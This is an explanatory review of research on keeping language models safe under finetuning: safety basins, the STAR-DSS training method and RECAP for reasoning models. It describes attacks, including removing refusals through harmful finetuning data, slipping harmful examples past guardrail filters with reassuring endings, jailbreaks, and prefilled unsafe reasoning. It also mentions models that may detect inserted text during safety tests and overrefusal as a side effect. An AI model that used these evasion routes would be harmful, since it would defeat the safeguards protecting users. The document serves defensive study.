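The disagreement probably comes from the type of test. In the first version of their paper, from May 2025, Chen and colleagues note that basins appear mainly when a model has to write out its answer. On a multiple-choice exam, a damaged model can still pick the right option some of the time, so its score falls gradually toward the level of guessing, whereas a written solution fails completely after one or two bad steps. Refusals are also written answers, so Peng was comparing two kinds of test as well as two kinds of ability. The evidence for the basin is good,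 since a separate group found it in other models, but the claim that it is unique to safety looks wrong.

They also found that, in the Llama and Qwen models they tested, the safety basin was about as large as the basin for basic language ability. A random change big enough to remove those models' refusals would therefore also leave them barely able to hold a conversation. The region around α = −0.25, where Peng found that Llama 2 was fluent but unsafe, may be small or absent in some models.

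Chen and colleagues also searched for the worst directions and found a steep drop there every time. Finetuning on adversarial data moves the weights almost exactly in those directions, while they expect ordinary finetuning that stays within the basin to preserve a model's earlier abilities. This agrees with the narrow directions that *AsFT* found by a different method. Chen and colleagues report that basins grow as models get larger, as Peng saw with the two sizes of Llama 2, and they prove that a basin's size limits the damage any finetuning can do. Width is therefore worth measuring, but VISAGE's current formula leaves most of it out.

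Peng does not appear to have published a reply to either paper. The newer models in these tests, including Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, all date from 2024, and there seems to be no public test of a leading 2026 model. Repeating the experiment requires the model's weights, so only the developers of closed models can run it on them.

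## Two training methods for keeping models safe

Mixing in safe examples during finetuning preserved refusals in Peng's safety basin experiments. But a company that finetunes models on its customers' data would need someone to write those examples, and the examples can cause overrefusal. In the NeurIPS paper *Shape it Up!*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed STAR-DSS, which doesn't need them. Peng's later method, RECAP, is for models that reason in writing before they answer.

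Both papers report a *safety score*, the percentage of responses to harmful requests that a judge, usually GPT-4o, rates as safe. Unlike with the attack success rate, a higher score means a safer model.

### Why filtering whole examples fails

The obvious defense is to run a guardrail model over the customer's data and discard every example it flags. Peng and colleagues found that this filter matched or beat many defenses that were more complex. They tested it by filtering PureBad, a dataset of only harmful examples, and finetuning Llama 3.2 1B on what remained. The finetuned model scored 79.23% on AdvBench when the filter was IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 2B, which missed 3% of the examples, and 56.35% when it was Llama Guard 3 8B, which missed 18%.

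A filter also accepts or rejects each example as a whole, but a response can be safe in some parts and unsafe in others. In the paper's illustration, a response about breaking into a database starts with a refusal, then offers a harmful script, then refuses again. The company must either keep the example and train the model on the script, or discard it and lose the refusals.

Customers can exploit this by adding a short reassuring statement to the end of every harmful response. When the researchers did so, Granite Guardian's miss rate rose from 3% to 34%, and the finetuned model's AdvBench score fell to 14.81%.

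### How STAR-DSS works

Peng and colleagues have the guardrail model read each response in stages, adding five tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. At each stage they compute a STAR score, short for "Safety Trajectory Assessment of Response":

s = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Here a and b are the guardrail's raw scores for the verdicts "safe" and "unsafe", so s is close to 1 when a is much larger than b and close to 0 when b is much larger than a. The paper interprets s as the chance that the response will stay safe if it continues, but the calculation only rates the text so far. That still handles a reassuring ending, because the harmful part has already received low scores by the time the ending appears.

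The scores then control the training. DSS stands for "dynamic safety shaping", and the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is a sum over all tokens of

s × (imitation error) + (1 − s) × λ × KL

The imitation error measures how badly the model predicts the customer's text, and plain finetuning uses only this term. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the original aligned model, and is zero when the two are identical. The researchers set λ, the weight on the KL term, to 0.5.

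If five tokens get a score of 0.9, their loss is 0.9 × (imitation error) + 0.05 × KL, which is close to plain finetuning. If they get a score of 0.1, the loss is 0.1 × (imitation error) + 0.45 × KL, so training mostly pushes the model to match the original model's predictions. The model still learns a little from the harmful text, because only a score of exactly zero would remove the imitation error from the loss.

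Qi and colleagues had already tried a similar method, which *Shape it Up!* calls Deep Token. It holds the model close to the original mainly during the first five tokens of a response, on the theory that safety depends on how an answer begins. A harmless opening longer than five tokens gets around it. On harmful examples with such openings, a model trained with Deep Token scored 0.96% on AdvBench and one trained with STAR-DSS scored 91.92%.

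### Results on harmful and mixed data

The main test again used PureBad, and both filtering and STAR-DSS used Granite Guardian 3.1 2B. HEx-PHI is another set of harmful requests, and MMLU is the multiple-choice exam from the safety basin tests.

| Llama 3.2 1B | AdvBench safety | HEx-PHI safety | MMLU accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 90.19% | 75.45% | 47.54% |
| Plain finetuning | 3.27% | 4.85% | 47.18% |
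| Deep Token | 51.54% | 35.76% | 46.52% |
| Filtering | 79.23% | 56.36% | 47.26% |
| STAR-DSS | 89.42% | 72.12% | 47.34% |

The paper's main reported result is a 20.41% improvement over filtering, the average of relative gains of 12.9% on AdvBench (from 79.23 to 89.42) and 28.0% on HEx-PHI (from 56.36 to 72.12). In percentage points, the gains are 10.2 and 15.8.

The test is also unrealistic as a business case. A company that received nothing but harmful examples could just return the original model, which scored slightly higher than STAR-DSS. Other tests varied the data and whether the company also had trusted safe examples to add:

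| Customer's data | Safe examples added | AdvBench, filtering | AdvBench, STAR-DSS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All harmful | no | 79.23% | 89.42% |
| All harmful | yes | 99.23% | 99.62% |
| 90% math problems, 10% harmful | yes | 94.23% | 97.50% |
| 95% math problems, 5% harmful | no | 55.19% | 95.00% |

With mostly harmless data and some trusted safe examples, STAR-DSS leads filtering by only about three points, and filtering does slightly better on the math the customer wanted (35.56% against 35.10%). A company that already has good safe data gains little from STAR-DSS.

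The last row is the strongest evidence for the method, although the paper reports it only in an appendix. A customer seems more likely to upload a useful dataset with a few bad examples than to upload only harmful text, and on the mixed dataset STAR-DSS leads by about 40 points. It also has the higher math score, 36.39% against 34.65%.

Oddly, filtering did worse with 5% harmful data than with 100%. One likely reason is that filtering an all-harmful dataset leaves almost nothing to train on, so the model hardly changes, whereas the math problems in the mixed dataset continue to change it. STAR-DSS may also benefit from keeping the harmful examples, because their low scores train the model to keep its original behavior in situations where it should refuse. Filtering removes that training. The paper doesn't test either explanation.

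### The bound and the guardrail

Peng and colleagues also prove a limit on how harmful the new model can become:

Harm(new) ≤ Harm(original) + √(2·KL) + guardrail error

Harm is the probability of a harmful response. KL is now the total over a whole response, averaged over prompts. The guardrail error is the highest chance that the guardrail misses a harmful piece of text. Suppose the original model gives harmful responses 10% of the time, KL is 0.02 and the guardrail error is 3%. The limit is then 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.03, or 33%.

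Once KL reaches 0.5, the middle term is √1 = 1, so the formula no longer limits how often the new model can be harmful. Over a 200-token response, a KL of 0.5 averages only 0.0025 per token. The appendix contains a tighter version, √(KL/2), which reaches 1 only when KL is 2.

The guardrail term is unnecessary. One step of the proof shows that Harm(new) ≤ Harm(original) + √(2·KL) for any finetuned model, however it was trained, and adding the guardrail error only loosens this limit. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that guardrail scores make training safer, so the case for STAR-DSS depends on the experiments.

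Those experiments suggest that a weak guardrail is not much of a problem for STAR-DSS. The paper's results don't support its claim that safety follows the guardrail's miss rate. Of the four guardrails, Llama Guard 3 8B gave STAR-DSS its best AdvBench score, 90.19%, despite an 18% miss rate. Granite Guardian 3.1 8B had a 3% miss rate and gave the worst score, 85.58%.

I would expect more trouble from harm that the guardrail doesn't recognize at all.

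The method treats text that scores near 1 throughout the same way plain finetuning does. Insecure code may be an example of such text. The paper's introduction mentions earlier work in which training on insecure code damaged a model's alignment, but the paper's experiments don't include that case.

The six models tested are small, with between 1 and 8 billion weights. Llama 2 7B kept its original AdvBench score of 99.81%. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 73.65% to 86.15% after training on harmful data. Staying close to the original model can't explain that rise, since at best it would preserve the original 73.65%.

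### RECAP and flawed reasoning

While STAR-DSS protects refusals that a model already has, RECAP (Robust Safety Alignment via Counter-Aligned Prefilling) trains reasoning models to refuse in the first place. Peng developed it at Meta and first posted the paper in October 2025. The latest version, *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), is dated August 31, 2026.

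Reasoning models tend to continue whatever reasoning they are given. The researchers took the first 200 words of reasoning from the least safe of five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (smaller models trained to imitate its reasoning) and had the other four continue it, which lowered their safety scores by an average of 36.4% in relative terms. Reasoning from the safest of the five raised the others' scores by an average of 91.7%, though most of that gain came from the smallest model, whose score rose from 14.01% to 51.12%. Qwen3-4B, which was safer than any of the five, became less safe when given either model's reasoning.

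Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards good final answers, and the model rarely has to rescue a bad line of thought along the way. RECAP makes it practice this by starting some of its reasoning badly:

- For harmful prompts, a weakly aligned 7-billion-weight model writes five pieces of reasoning, and Llama Guard picks out an unsafe one.
- For harmless prompts, the researchers first finetune that same model on safety data until it refuses too much, then use its reasoning for refusing.

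They cut each piece to 500 words and insert it as the start of the reasoning for about half of the safety and overrefusal prompts. The model being trained has to continue from there. Its reward depends only on the final answer, and it is trained only on the tokens it wrote itself, so it never learns to imitate the flawed start.

The model makes 16 attempts at each prompt, and the training algorithm, DAPO, compares them:

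advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If four attempts earned 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the average would be 0.3 and the standard deviation about 0.35. The attempt that recovered would get an advantage of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6, which makes the model more likely to recover next time. DAPO skips prompts where the attempts all fail or all do well. This may be part of why RECAP works, since a model that always refuses a plain harmful request learns nothing more from it but might still fail after a bad start.

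The training set has 1,000 harmful prompts, 1,000 harmless ones that models tend to refuse, and 3,000 math problems, which get no flawed starts. Granite Guardian 3.1 8B provides the safety reward. A Llama model scores answers to the harmless prompts 0, 0.5 or 1 for helpfulness, and math answers earn a reward if they are correct.

### Safety, overrefusal and mathematics

Peng and colleagues trained two of the DeepSeek-distilled models, with 8 and 14 billion weights. The most direct comparison is with DAPO on the same data without flawed starts:

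| Test | 8B original | 8B DAPO | 8B RECAP | 14B DAPO | 14B RECAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests (StrongREJECT) | 57.83 | 96.81 | 99.68 | 99.04 | 99.04 |
| The same, after a flawed start | 45.05 | 79.23 | 98.70 | 80.51 | 98.08 |
| Jailbreaks (WildJailbreak) | 24.40 | 72.90 | 88.75 | 77.60 | 91.65 |
| Jailbreaks (Fortress) | 60.83 | 68.86 | 86.84 | 67.85 | 80.17 |
| Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | 90.40 | 78.00 | 91.87 | 96.80 | 96.80 |
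| Harmless requests answered (Fortress) | 90.00 | 82.80 | 91.80 | 95.00 | 97.60 |
| Math (MATH500) | 81.00 | 82.20 | 83.60 | 88.80 | 90.00 |
| Math (AIME 2024) | 70.00 | 66.67 | 70.00 | 86.67 | 86.67 |

The paper reports average relative gains over DAPO of 12.3% on direct harmful requests, 21.0% on jailbreaks and 7.8% on overrefusal. In percentage points, these are about 10, 15 and 6.

Nearly all of the first gain comes from the version with flawed starts, because DAPO alone already handles plain harmful requests. The jailbreak results are more impressive because the training carried over to a different kind of attack, one with no inserted reasoning.

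DAPO isn't always the strongest competitor, however. Supervised finetuning alone on STAR-1, a set of safety reasoning examples unrelated to the STAR score, brought the 14B model to 79.05 on Fortress, only 1.1 points below RECAP's 80.17. On WildJailbreak, RECAP leads STAR-1 by 17 points.

RECAP's overrefusal gain is mostly in the 8B model, where DAPO cut the share of XSTest requests answered from 90.40% to 78.00% and RECAP avoided the loss. DAPO's loss was smaller when the researchers replaced the graded safety reward with a simple safe-or-unsafe one. DAPO then scored 89.20% and RECAP 95.20%, which halved the gap between them.

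A cautious interpretation of the math results is that RECAP does not harm performance. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the 8B model's lead over DAPO amounts to one problem. Peng and colleagues don't claim to know what caused the small improvements.

Since Granite Guardian supplied the reward, the model could have learned to score well with automatic judges without becoming safer, so three people rated 250 of the responses. They judged 92.8% of RECAP's responses and 82.0% of DAPO's to be safe. Their ratings were very close to GPT-4o's.

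### What the flawed starts contribute

In further experiments on the 8B model, the researchers gave flawed starts only to harmful prompts and varied one setting at a time. Safety was best when only some of these prompts had a flawed start. When all of them did, the model no longer learned to begin reasoning safely on its own. Longer starts helped up to 500 words, but at 700 both safety and helpfulness declined.

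Replacing the flawed starts with safe ones made the model less safe than using no starts at all. This is good evidence for the idea behind RECAP because it rules out the possibility that any extra reasoning would have helped. When the start is already safe, the model can get a reward just by continuing from it.

More flawed starts on harmful prompts also increased overrefusal, which probably explains why the full method includes the opposite kind for harmless prompts.

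The paper attributes the improvement to self-reflection, in which the model notices and revises its own reasoning. When the 14B model's reasoning started out flawed, GPT-4o found self-reflection in 83.4% of it with RECAP and 59.7% with DAPO. The attack tests suggest that reflection is only part of the explanation, and that the model also learned to give a safe answer that contradicts the reasoning before it. In one test, the attacker supplies the entire reasoning and the model writes only the final answer, so it cannot reflect first. RECAP still scored 98.08 on the 8B model and 96.49 on the 14B model, compared with 70.29 and 73.48 for DAPO.

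Another test repeated the flawed start after the model had recovered from it. Over three rounds, DAPO's score fell from 79.23 to 69.65, while RECAP's fell only from 98.72 to 97.44.

A model might pass tests like these by noticing that someone else wrote the text. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues investigate whether models can do this and warn that it could undermine safety tests that rely on inserted text. RECAP's jailbreak results best answer this concern because those tests insert no text. The model also tended to reflect later than it probably would if it were only noticing the inserted text. In 68.9% of cases where it reflected after a flawed start, it first did so after the opening quarter of its own reasoning.

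### Cost, publication and outside tests

In the original abstract, Peng and colleagues wrote that RECAP needs "no additional training cost" beyond ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the latest abstract, they claim only that it needs no extra optimization steps or changes to the model's architecture, though the conclusion still says "no additional cost". The abstract's new wording is more accurate, because someone has to finetune the overcautious model, generate the flawed starts and check them. This preparation probably takes little compute compared with the main training, which used 32 GPUs for the smaller model and 64 for the larger one.

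The claim that RECAP doesn't increase the compute needed to run the finished model holds up on average. Across the nine tests, the 14B model trained with RECAP wrote about 3% more tokens than the one trained with DAPO. Its answers to plain harmful requests were about 49% longer, but those answers are short to begin with.

Peng's website lists the paper as "In submission, 2025", and the August 2026 version doesn't name a conference or journal. No outside group seems to have published a test of RECAP. The closest related work is *AdvChain* (2026), an ICLR paper by Zhu and colleagues on another training method meant to reduce jailbreaks, hijacked reasoning and overrefusal together. They report improvements on all three without a loss of reasoning ability, so it would be useful to compare the two methods directly.
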